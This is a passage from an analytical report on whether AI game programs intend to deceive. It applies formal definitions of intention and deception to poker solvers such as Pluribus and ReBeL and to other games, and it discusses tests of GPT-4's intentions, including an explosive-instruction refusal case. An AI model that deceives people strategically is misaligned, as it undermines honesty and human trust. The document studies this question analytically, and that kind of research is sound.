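*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of intention. In its first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knows that the fire will destroy the car, but he doesn't intend it to. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the insurance money anyway.

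Their Definition 6 makes this exact. Suppose an agent follows policy π. Let O be the variables whose outcomes we are asking about, and let *e* be the setting that actually occurs. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in *e* if it meets three conditions:

1. Some set of variables Y includes O, and each variable in Y has a set of settings in which we will fix its outcome. For every variable in O, these settings include *e*. Write W for the whole collection of settings.
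2. Among the alternatives the agent could have followed, there is a policy π̂ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(Y_π|W)].

3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller sets of settings, satisfy this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the agent's average total payoff from π. The right side is its average total payoff from π̂ when each variable in Y is fixed, in the settings chosen for that variable, at the value it would have had under π. If the inequality holds, π̂ is at least as good as π once those outcomes are guaranteed, so the outcomes were the reason for choosing π.

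Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurance pays Bob 10 and losing the garage costs him 4, so the fire earns him 6 and doing nothing earns 0. If we guarantee the payment, doing nothing earns 10. Since 6 ≤ 10, Bob intends to get the payment. If we guarantee only the destruction of the car, doing nothing still earns 0, and the inequality fails. It holds if we guarantee both outcomes, but the payment is enough on its own, so the third condition excludes the car's destruction from what Bob intends.

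The definition uses a set of outcomes because people often have several reasons for one act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If one of these benefits were guaranteed, she might still give for the sake of the others. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but the definition excludes it from her reasons by requiring the set to be minimal.

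The sets of settings matter when an agent intends an outcome in only some cases. In the war game, if we treat the opponent's reply as a fixed rule, always defending averages 2.9 and the honest strategy averages 2.8. Guaranteeing that the opponent holds back when the signaller is weak raises the honest strategy's average to 3. When the signaller is strong, both strategies defend, so no guarantee is needed. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

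This result depends on which alternatives we allow. If the only alternative were always to retreat, guaranteed safety would raise its average only to 2.1, so the inequality would fail. The same signaller playing the same way would then not have this intention. Definition 6 leaves the choice of alternatives to whoever applies it.

Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that must get beans and work the espresso machine to fetch coffee intends to do both, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. This matters for deception because deceivers usually want their target to hold a false belief only as a means to something else.

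Definition 6 also depends on how the agent understands the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. For Definition 6 to give this result, the causal graph must show the world as Louis understands it, with his uncle and the pedestrian as two different people.

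### Intention read off behaviour

We usually don't know how a program sees the world or exactly what it values. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, behavioural intention, which is their Definition 13. It describes the agent as a policy oracle, Γ, a function that takes any version of a situation and gives the policy the agent would follow in it. Let M be the actual situation, in which the agent follows π. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y if

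Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed at its π-values in the settings W),

where Y and the settings are again as small as possible. In other words, the agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change what it does. This definition doesn't refer to the agent's payoffs or to its picture of the world.

Their Theorem 14 states that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that its policy has the highest possible average payoff however we change the situation. The second is that the agent follows π rather than the alternative π̂ only if π earns strictly more.

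The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they would have had under π doesn't change what π earns. If an optimal agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must earn at least as much as π, which is the inequality in Definition 6. Conversely, if π̂ earns more once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal agent has to switch. If the two earn the same, an optimal agent could choose either, and by the second assumption it switches.

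The second assumption can easily fail. If Bob lost nothing by burning the garage, a guaranteed payment would make him indifferent between starting the fire and not, and he might start it anyway. Equilibrium strategies contain many such ties. A's bluff, for example, earns the same as a check.

Ward and colleagues apply behavioural intention to trained programs. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as before, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

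Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another test had a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 responded differently once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the remark may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. With a language model, we can guarantee an outcome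 only by changing the prompt, which may change other things too.

This version of the intentional definition is therefore behavioural as well. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions they use "only refer to agent behaviour". But the causal-game definition depends on how an agent would act if something were different, while Park and colleagues' definition depends on what an agent's actions regularly do to others.

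That difference is enough to classify Shkolnikov's coin-tossing system correctly. The system would toss the same coins whether or not its user was certain to be fooled, so it does not intend to fool anyone.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that Definition 13 can apply to anything that adapts, which is still a very wide range of systems. They think the definition is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, similarly treats agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

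Whether the flash is intended also depends on whether the agent that adapts is the individual or the lineage. Suppose Photinus males started landing beside Photuris females whether or not the females flashed. An individual female might keep flashing, though selection would probably weaken the habit over many generations. She may therefore have no intention to lure anyone. If the lineage is the agent, the flash is intended, and the causal-game definition comes close to the functional one.

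### Whether inner states are needed

Thormann calls a definition behavioural if it doesn't refer to any belief-like or desire-like state of the deceiver. The causal-game definition does refer to such states, so Thormann's main objection, that behavioural definitions count honest mistakes as deception, doesn't apply to it. For example, the language model that said there was a seahorse emoji would have answered differently if it had learned that none existed, so under this definition it believed its answer and did not deceive anyone.

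Thormann also objects that behavioural definitions count reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead out of fear, as deception. The causal-game definition excludes these cases, because an opossum that would play dead even if the predator were certain to leave does not intend to fool it.

Thormann's own definition requires something inside the deceiver. It uses less demanding versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires (the "g" is for "generalised"). An entity has them if it has states that meet two conditions:

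1. A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
2. The states can combine in different ways, so that changing either the g-belief or the g-desire changes the behaviour.

A thermostat has both information and a motive, though only about temperature. It combines a reading with a target, and changing either can change what it does. A table has neither, since it can't respond differently to anything. An animal's warning call that always triggers the same flight is not evidence of either, because the information and the motive are not separate.

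Thormann then rebuilds the traditional definition. An entity strategically deceives another if

1. its behaviour causes the other to g-believe something false, or keeps the other from g-believing the truth,
2. it g-believes the truth itself, and
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that the other have the false g-belief (or lack the true one), together with a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

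Thormann uses "function" in the same sense as Artiga and Paternotte, but applies it to the inner states that produce the deceptive behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. These states may come from training, so a program can meet the definition without having chosen its own goals. Shkolnikov, whose definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead, also allows the deceiver's objective to come from outside.

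Thormann imagines a game-playing program that meets the definition. During training, it develops states that track whether a certain move will make its opponent believe something, and these states cause it to make the move when that belief would improve its chances of winning. The program would deceive strategically, though it could do so only about the game.

Park and colleagues left the dispute over inner states open in their appendix. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Dennett, hold that an agent has a belief if that belief best explains what the agent does, while representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, require an inner representation. Thormann's definition leans towards the representationalist view, though Thormann thinks it could be reworded to fit the interpretationist one.

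Sahbane and colleagues' belief test is close to interpretationism. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda choose an interpretational view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), partly because that view is more liberal. They still think deception requires beliefs, because an agent that has none can't really mislead anyone.

The two definitions can classify the same program differently. Suppose a program learns the reward for each action in the war game by trial and error, and relearns the rewards whenever the game changes. It always defends in the original game, but becomes honest if the game is changed so that the opponent can't attack. The program deceives under the causal-game definition, but under Thormann's it deceives only if some state inside it represents what the opponent will believe, and a record of each action's reward may not be such a state.

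Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that does not fully close this gap. It implies that an agent which adapts almost optimally to changes in its environment must encode an approximately correct causal model of that environment, so a program that adapted this well would contain more than a list of scores. But the variables in the graph of the war game include the opponent's actions but not its beliefs. A program could therefore encode the whole graph, including the fact that a retreat brings an attack, without representing that the opponent would think the program weak.

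## What an equilibrium solver computes, and whether it represents beliefs

Several well-known poker programs have published methods, so we don't have to guess what they represent. Training adds up payoffs and stores no statement about what anyone thinks. But some programs also calculate during play, and two of these, Pluribus and a successor called ReBeL, track the probability an outside observer would give each possible hand, which comes much closer to a belief.

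### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs of the 2010s learned by counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) reports that for at least six years every competitive program in the annual computer poker contest had used some form of CFR.

CFR works on information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. The betting game has three: A with a strong hand, A with a weak hand, and B facing a bet. The last covers two situations, since A's hand may be strong or weak.

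The program plays both sides, usually starting at random. In every round it goes through the same steps for each information set I:

1. It works out the counterfactual value of each action a, written v(I, a). This is the player's average payoff from choosing a and then following the current strategies, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to I.
2. It subtracts v(I), the value of the player's current mixture of actions. The difference is the regret of a for that round, which is positive if a would have done better than the mixture.
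3. It adds the regret to a running total, R(I, a).
4. In the next round, it chooses each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

probability of a = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b),

where R⁺ is the total or zero, whichever is larger, and the sum runs over all the actions b available at I. If no total is positive, the program usually gives every action the same probability.

"Regret" here means only the result of a subtraction. The solver's result is the average of the strategies from all the rounds, not the strategy from the last round. In general, the average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own earlier choices made I more likely. In the betting game nobody acts twice, so a plain average is enough.

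### The first rounds of the betting game

To avoid fractions, we count chips over two deals, one with each hand. Betting the weak hand is then worth 2 − 4c, where c is the probability that B calls, and checking is worth 0. For B, folding is worth 0, while calling wins 4 chips each time the bet was made with the weak hand and loses 2 each time it was made with the strong hand.

| Round | A bets a weak hand | B calls a bet | Value of a weak bet | Value of a call |
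| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2 | −2 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 67% | 0% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8–10 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 100% | 45% | 0.18 | 2 |

In round 1 everyone chooses at random. A call is worth 1 and B's mixture of calling and folding is worth 0.5, so calling gets a regret of +0.5 and folding gets −0.5. Only calling has a positive total regret, so B calls every bet in round 2. A also learns to bet every strong hand and does so from then on.

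In round 2, betting with a weak hand loses 2 chips, checking gets 0, and A's mixture averages −1. The regrets are −1 for betting and +1 for checking, so A stops bluffing. In round 3, B still calls, now only against strong hands, and loses 2 chips by calling. B's total regrets become 0.5 for calling and 1.5 for folding, so in round 4 B calls with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 1/4.

Against an opponent who calls a quarter of the time, a weak bet wins 2 chips three times in four and loses 2 the other time, for an average gain of 1, while a check still earns 0. The total for betting a weak hand rises from −3 to −2, which is still too low for A to bluff. After two more rounds it is 2, against 1 for checking, and in round 7 A bluffs with two weak hands in three. That is more than half, so calling is profitable again, but B's total for calling is still far below zero and B doesn't start to call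 until round 11.

Some newer versions shorten these delays. One of them, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In the betting game, this reset would bring A's bluffs back in round 5.

The strategies keep swinging in this way, but their averages settle. After 30 rounds, A has bluffed with 38 per cent of weak hands on average, and B has called 53 per cent of bets. In equilibrium, both figures are 50 per cent. An opponent who folded to every bet would limit A's averaged strategy to 1.38 chips a hand, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

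### Why the averages approach an equilibrium

Choosing actions in proportion to their positive regret keeps the regret totals small. Brown and colleagues state that after T rounds, no total at an information set exceeds Δ√n√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs and n is the number of actions. The average regret per round is therefore at most Δ√n/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the betting game payoffs run from −2 to 4, so after a million rounds A's average regret, summed over both information sets, is at most 0.017 chips a hand. In practice the average falls much faster than the bound.

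If both players have small average regret, their averaged strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither player's average regret exceeds ε, and let v be A's average payoff over all the rounds. Then no fixed strategy would have earned A more than v + ε on average against B's play, and a fixed strategy earns the same average against B's play as it does against B's averaged strategy. B's gains are A's losses, so by the same reasoning no fixed strategy of B's holds A's averaged strategy below v − ε. If both players use their averaged strategies, A therefore earns between v − ε and v + ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing.

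The second step fails if one player's gain isn't the other's loss, and with three or more players there is no single opponent to apply it to. That is why the guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. (The chips in the betting game add up to 2 rather than 0, but a constant total works just as well.)

### What the program stores

According to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), CFR needs storage proportional to the number of information sets times the number of actions. For the betting game, everything the solver learns is held in twelve numbers, six regret totals and six running sums for the averages.

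Pluribus stored the same two kinds of number. Its training procedure, given as pseudocode in the supplement to Brown and Sandholm's paper, keeps a regret total for each action and, for the first betting round, a count of how often the program chose it. For later rounds, Brown and Sandholm averaged snapshots of the strategy. They also made the game smaller by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes, which still left 665 million possible sequences of actions. Training took eight days on one server and reached 414 million of them.

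A's totals for a weak hand depend on how often B calls, not on why, so none of these numbers describes what B thinks. In round 4, a bluff gains because B folds three times in four, and the total would be the same whether B folded that often out of fear or at random.

B's side of the calculation comes closer to a belief. To value a call, the solver weighs A's weak bets against A's strong ones. In equilibrium the weights are 1/2 and 1, so the share of weak bets is 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3, which is the probability that a calibrated B assigns to a bluff. But the solver never has to do that division. It uses the weights, which describe A's card, to improve B's calls, and doesn't use them on A's side of the calculation.

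Replacing the table with a neural network doesn't change this. Brown and colleagues trained a network of about 99,000 parameters to estimate regrets in a form of poker with over a billion information sets. The network takes a player's information set as input and outputs a number for each action.

### Libratus and the statistics it ignored

In 2017 the program Libratus became the first to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It played 120,000 hands against four of them and won by about $1.8 million in chips. When its designers took questions from the public that December (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA Series*), someone asked whether the program was better at recognising bluffs. They replied that it "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent" and never looked at its opponents' cards, even after a hand in which the players had shown them.

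The poker program used only its own cards, the shared cards and the betting in the current hand. By agreement with the professionals, it ignored how long they took to act, although they were free to study its timing. Sandholm and Brown thought it was more important for the program not to reveal its own habits, such as never bluffing.

Libratus therefore had no information from which to infer a particular player's habits. Solvers might have beliefs of some other kind, since a program can ignore an opponent's history and still calculate what the betting in the current hand implies about everyone's cards.

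### Pluribus's hand as seen from outside

Pluribus calculates a probability for every pair of cards that each player could hold, "including Pluribus itself", from the point of view of an outside observer. There are 1,326 possible pairs, so each starts at 1/1,326. As the hand goes on, Pluribus updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Brown and Sandholm call the result a "belief distribution". The strategy from training, which they call the blueprint, is too coarse for most of a hand, so after the first betting round Pluribus uses this distribution to search for a better strategy while it plays.

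A poker program that can see its own cards must still calculate how it would play other hands, because the value of a bet depends on what it would have done with them. Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus therefore first calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold, balancing its bets across them, and then acts with the hand it has.

If A played the betting game this way, its record after a bet would give its own hand a 1/3 probability of being weak and a 2/3 probability of being strong, even when A could see that its card was weak. B would assign the same probabilities to A's hand. So the premise that such programs merely add up payoffs is true of the blueprint's training but false of the search.

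The outside observer is idealised, however, and differs from any real opponent in two ways. First, a real opponent holds two of the 52 cards and so knows that only 1,225 pairs are left for Pluribus. Loeliger, for example, had a king and could rule out every pair that contained it. The second and larger difference is that the observer knows Pluribus's strategy, which Loeliger didn't. The distribution would have been the same even if he had been convinced that the program never bluffed.

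Pluribus has no access to the other players' strategies, so it estimates their cards by calculating what it would have done in their position and assuming they did the same. This assumption may be false. Brown and Sandholm call the method "unsafe search" and warn that in some cases it leads to strategies that are easy to exploit. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always searches again from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have played differently from how it would have during that round.

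The search also has to allow for what opponents may do after the point where it stops. From there, each simulated player chooses among four strategies for the rest of the game. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities. This covers a range of opponent behavior without modeling what opponents think.

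### ReBeL and public belief states

ReBeL goes further and makes these probabilities part of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which two players each get one card from a pack of 52 and can fold, call or raise. Suppose instead that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold. The referee then looks at the player's actual card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for that card.

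Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can all work out the new probability of each card. In the betting game, A would announce "I bet every strong hand and half of the weak ones". If the referee then says "bet", A and B both put the chance of a weak hand at 1/3.

This new game has no private information, and good play in it is the same as in the original. Its positions are public belief states, which consist of what everyone has seen and the probability that each player holds each card. In the referee's game, that makes 104 probabilities.

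*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why a program needs the probabilities. If a network is given only the public actions, the position it evaluates has no definite value. In the betting game, for example, B's position after a bet is worth nothing if one bet in three is a bluff, but if A bets every hand, B can call and expect to win 1 chip.

ReBeL plays against itself to train a network that estimates the value of public belief states, and uses the network to search ahead. Over 7,500 hands of two-player hold'em, it beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus.

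The method assumes that the players' strategies are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an opponent would eventually work out a player's strategy in repeated play. The assumption holds during training, because the program plays itself, but it fails against a person, so ReBeL cannot determine the true public belief state in that case.

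When ReBeL searches, it picks one round of its own calculation at random and assumes that all the players are using the strategies from that round. If it always used its best estimate, a tiny error could lead it to make the same choice every time, and an opponent who knew this could exploit it. With the random choice, ReBeL plays close to an equilibrium on average. This method is surprising if we think of the public belief state as a theory about the opponent, because an agent trying to find out what Kim believed would have no reason to choose at random between its own old strategies.

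### An ideal observer's belief and an opponent's

The two kinds of belief can lead to different play. Suppose B wrongly thinks that A never bluffs. After a bet, B assigns a probability of 0 to a weak hand and always folds. A solver that tracks the public probability keeps it at 1/3, still bluffs with half of the weak hands and earns 1.5 chips per hand. A player who recognized B's actual belief would bluff with every weak hand and earn 2 chips per hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that responds to patterns in a particular opponent's play.

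ReBeL and Pluribus still have more than a list of payoffs. Playing as A, either program would have the weak card among its inputs, and its public distribution would give A a 2/3 probability of holding a strong hand. A calibrated opponent would assign that same probability, so in equilibrium it matches B's belief exactly. It also affects the choice of action, because the search uses it to calculate which bets opponents can profitably call. Whether that is enough for the program to intend B's mistake is a further question.

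Later poker programs still combine equilibrium-finding with neural networks. *PokerSkill* (2026) names GTO Wizard's proprietary program as the strongest of this type. It also computes its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* reports that, across 150,000 hands, the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker contest, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per hundred hands against their usual opponents.

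### Two learning methods in a small poker game

Programs also learn to bluff without using regret totals or public probabilities. Začiragić and colleagues studied two bluffing programs. One used CFR, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the payoff of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs played Leduc hold'em, in which each player has one private card and a single shared card appears halfway through, but with a full pack rather than the usual six cards. They trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played 100,000 more.

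The researchers counted bluffs in two ways. The simpler rule counted any raise with a card below ten and no pair. The other, a rough version of their formal definition, compared the player's hand with the hands usually held when making the same raise. They counted a bluff as successful if the opponent folded at once.

| | Bluffs attempted | Success, simple rule | Success, statistical rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
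| CFR | More | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | Fewer | 34% | 39% |

How often a program's bluffs succeed depends mostly on its opponent, though Začiragić and colleagues take the similar success rates as a sign that the programs had reached similar levels of skill. In the betting game, B can't tell bluffs from other bets and folds to half of all bets, so half of A's bluffs succeed however A chose them. In the study, each program bluffed only against the other, and both tended to call before the shared card appeared and fold after it.

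Under the simple rule, CFR bluffed more often as its card improved, up to the cut-off at nine. Začiragić and colleagues compare this to human players, who like to bluff with hands that have some chance of winning. A program that just raised more often with better cards would produce the same pattern.

The CFR program was also not a full solver. It trained against DQN instead of itself, so the usual guarantee of converging to an equilibrium didn't apply, and the researchers acknowledge that it had not reached one. DQN's bluffs are more telling here, because DQN learns only an estimated payoff for each action.

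### Newer programs for other games of hidden information

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) describes Solly, a program that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player has a few secret digits and bids on how many of one digit all the players hold in total, such as "four 2s". The others can raise the bid or challenge it. If all the others challenge a bid, the bidder may raise it once. Wall Street traders who play the game use this option both to probe and to bluff.

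Solly is model-free, meaning that it learns which actions lead to good results without planning ahead through possible continuations. Its network takes in the state of the game and gives a probability for each bid. It doesn't adapt during play. Solly played former Wall Street players in three versions of the game, with 100 hands of each. It won 48 per cent of the two-player hands with three digits each, 55 per cent of the two-player hands with five digits each, and 54 per cent of the three-player hands. Dewey and colleagues call this elite human level, but 100 hands are too few to show whether Solly was better or worse than its opponents in any version.

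In the three-player game, Solly replaced its bid in about 33 per cent of hands, compared with about 8 per cent for each human. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to bluff. But a player with a strong hand may also want to replace a bid, so the figure isn't a count of bluffs.

In a 2026 revision, they gave Solly's probabilities to language models playing against it, and most of the models improved. Another player could use what Solly had learned when given only a list of numbers, with no explanation of what anyone was thinking.

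Generals.io is a war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program whose only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues write that deception "emerges naturally" in the game, for example when a feint on one side covers an attack on the other. This remark is about the game's rules, not how often the program feints.

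Its inputs include the opponent's total army and territory over the last 512 turns, which help it infer what the opponent is doing out of sight. Nobody built in an estimate of what the opponent believes. A network might still develop one if it helped to win, as in Thormann's imagined program, and we can't rule that out for Solly or for this program by looking at the reward or the list of inputs.

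Ataraxos, the Stratego program, contains a part called a belief network, which learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces by training on self-play games, where the true positions were available. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces and plays out its options against them. It uses samples because Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for ReBeL's method, which needs a probability for each one.

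These beliefs are about the opponent's pieces. The belief network doesn't predict what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces, which is the belief that a bluff would exploit. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports that Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, knew in advance that the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks and 20 games to find a weakness, and won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

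## Whether a solver's bluff is meant to mislead

A program can track what an outside observer would think of its hand and still not be bluffing in order to mislead anyone. Under Definition 6, an exact test of purpose from Ward and colleagues, a player intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative strategy at least as good. They don't apply the test to poker, so what follows is this report's own derivation. Taken literally, the definition implies that A's equilibrium bluff in the betting game isn't meant to achieve anything.

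### A bluff that earns no more than a check

Definition 6 covers a single decision-maker, so B's play has to count as part of the environment, like the deal of the cards. B calls half of all bets, whatever A does. A bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones. To find out why A bluffs, we can compare A's strategy with the natural alternative, which is the same strategy without the bluffs.

Both strategies average 3 chips with a strong hand and 0 with a weak one, so each earns

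½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

Under the definition, A intends the outcomes in a smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the honest strategy at least as good as bluffing. The honest strategy is already as good with nothing guaranteed, so the only such set is empty. Relative to the honest strategy, A therefore doesn't intend B to fold or to misjudge the hand.

The same thing happens whenever a player mixes actions in equilibrium. The mixed actions must be equally good for the player, or the player would do better by dropping one of them. Against a fixed opponent, the player therefore has no reason, under Definition 6, to include one of those actions rather than leave it out.

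The war game had no such tie, because the signaller earned strictly more by always defending than by playing honestly.

The behavioural version of the definition gives a different result for the bluff. It depends on whether A would act differently if we guaranteed the outcome. Suppose we guarantee that A gets the pot in the deals where a bluff would have won it, even if A checks. On the hands that A would have bluffed, a check now earns 1 chip on average and a bet still earns 0, so an optimal player stops bluffing. A's behaviour doesn't change if we guarantee no outcomes, so the empty set is no longer enough. By this test, A bluffs in order to win the pot.

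Theorem 14 was supposed to make the two definitions agree, but it assumes that a player prefers one strategy to another only if the first earns strictly more. Ward and colleagues describe this as departing from a baseline only for a higher payoff. If honesty is the baseline, such a player never makes the equilibrium bluff against a fixed B. *Discovering Agents* breaks ties similarly, by giving each agent a fixed order of preference among equally good rules. Whether A bluffs then depends on where bluffing comes in that order, and we can't infer the bluff's purpose from its place there.

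The behavioural answer seems better here. Suppose Dana enjoys walking to work by the river exactly as much as she minds the extra ten minutes. She would be just as happy taking the bus, but today she walks. We would still say that she walks for the view, and she would take the bus if it had the same view. A's bluff likewise has a benefit, the pots it wins, and a cost, the chips it loses when B calls. The two happen to cancel out, and Definition 6 depends only on the total.

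### Opponents who don't call half the time

The tie also disappears as soon as B calls at any other rate. The table compares A's two strategies against three fixed opponents.

| B calls | A's average without bluffs | A's average with equilibrium bluffs | What A intends by bluffing (Definition 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% of bets | 1.25 | 1.5 | To win the pot |
| 50% of bets | 1.5 | 1.5 | Nothing |
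| 75% of bets | 1.75 | 1.5 | Nothing |

In the first row, B folds too often. If we guaranteed A the pots that its bluffs win, the honest strategy would average 1.625, more than the 1.5 it has to match. Guaranteeing only some of those pots would be enough, but any of them could be among the ones we need, so the definition counts each as intended.

A's strategy is the same in all three rows, and it is odd for a player's purpose to depend on habits of the opponent that the player doesn't track. Definition 6 can avoid this if we draw the game as the player sees it. For a solver trained only against itself, the relevant opponent is then the copy it trained against. But in the training run described earlier, that copy kept changing. In round 2 it always called, so A's bluffs had no purpose. In round 8 it never called, and the bluffs had a purpose because they raised A's average from 1 to 2. Against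 the copy's averaged strategy after 30 rounds, which calls 53 per cent of bets, a bluff loses about an eighth of a chip.

The tie depends on the simplicity of the game as well. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, describes the poker model of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which hands come in many strengths. The first player bets the highest and lowest hands and checks those in between, and the low hands bluff every time. We can solve this model with the stakes of the betting game, giving each player a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. A bluffs with the lowest ninth of hands and B calls with the top four ninths. A's worst hand therefore earns

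5/9 × 2 − 4/9 × 2 = 2/9

of a chip by betting and nothing by checking. Slightly better hands have more to gain from a check, because they sometimes win when the players compare cards, and only a hand at the very edge of the bluffing range is indifferent. For nearly every bluff in this game, Definition 6 could find a reason.

Norman shows that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In the new solution, the low hands bluff at random. Bluffing and honesty still need not be equally good for these hands, because a hand that mixes only between bet sizes may do better with any of them than with a check. So the betting game does not show that poker bluffs in general have no purpose.

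### Bluffing as part of a whole strategy

So far B has played the same way whatever A does. If B learns how A plays, leaving out the bluffs costs A half a chip per hand, because B then folds to every bet. So A again strictly prefers to bluff, but for a different purpose.

We could make up the half chip by guaranteeing that B still calls half of A's strong bets, which would bring the honest strategy's average back to 1.5. Guaranteeing the pots that A's bluffs win would add only a quarter of a chip. Those pots and half of the guaranteed calls would together be enough, so Definition 6 doesn't strictly exclude the pots, but the calls are enough on their own. Against an opponent who adapts, then, A has good reason to bluff even if it cares only about being paid when its hand is strong.

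If A never bluffed, B would know that a bet meant a strong hand. Because A sometimes bluffs, B can be only 2/3 confident that it does. A gains by keeping B uncertain, an unusual way to mislead that is closer to withholding information than to planting a false belief.

Can a solver bluff for this reason? The benefit is indirect, since A's rule for weak hands affects B's rule for calling, which affects what A wins with strong hands. *Discovering Agents* gives a similar example, in which a player's action has no direct effect on that player's own payoff, but the rule for choosing the action affects it because the other player responds to that rule. The paper's method assumes that agents don't exploit such indirect effects, and the paper leaves open which agents learn to.

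In each round, counterfactual regret minimization holds B's current strategy fixed, and the running total for betting a weak hand includes only what weak bets earn. The calls that A's strong bets attract count toward a separate total, so the algorithm doesn't exploit the path directly. The half chip results from two calculations, one for each side, running against each other, and neither optimizes for it.

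People who choose a solver for its guarantee, however, do have a strict preference. They are choosing a whole strategy, bluffs included, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees A 1.5 chips against any opponent, while the honest strategy guarantees only 1. Sandholm and Brown came close to saying this about Libratus when they prioritized hiding the program's own habits over studying its opponents'. If anyone meant the bluffs to keep opponents guessing, it was probably the designers.

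### What B believes when B tosses a coin

Besides intention, deception in a causal game requires the victim to have a false belief. B would fold if it could see that the hand was strong and call if it could see that the hand was weak. Under the belief test that Sahbane and colleagues use, B therefore "believes" the hand is strong when it folds and weak when it calls. In equilibrium B tosses a coin to choose between folding and calling, so its "belief" depends on the coin.

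| A's hand | B's coin | What B believes by the test | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Fold | The hand is strong | No |
| Weak | Call | The hand is weak | Yes |
| Strong | Fold | The hand is strong | Yes |
| Strong | Call | The hand is weak | No |

Since A bets twice as many strong hands as weak ones, most of B's false beliefs come from bets that weren't bluffs.

The last row compares A's strategy with one that checks every strong hand and is otherwise the same. This alternative averages only 1, but it would match A's strategy if we guaranteed it the extra chips that A wins when B calls, so A intends those calls. B falsely believes that the hand is weak, and A doesn't believe it. All three of Sahbane and colleagues' conditions therefore hold, and betting a strong hand counts as deception. A's bluff, compared with honesty, fails the condition about intention, so the causal-game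 definition classifies the two bets the wrong way round.

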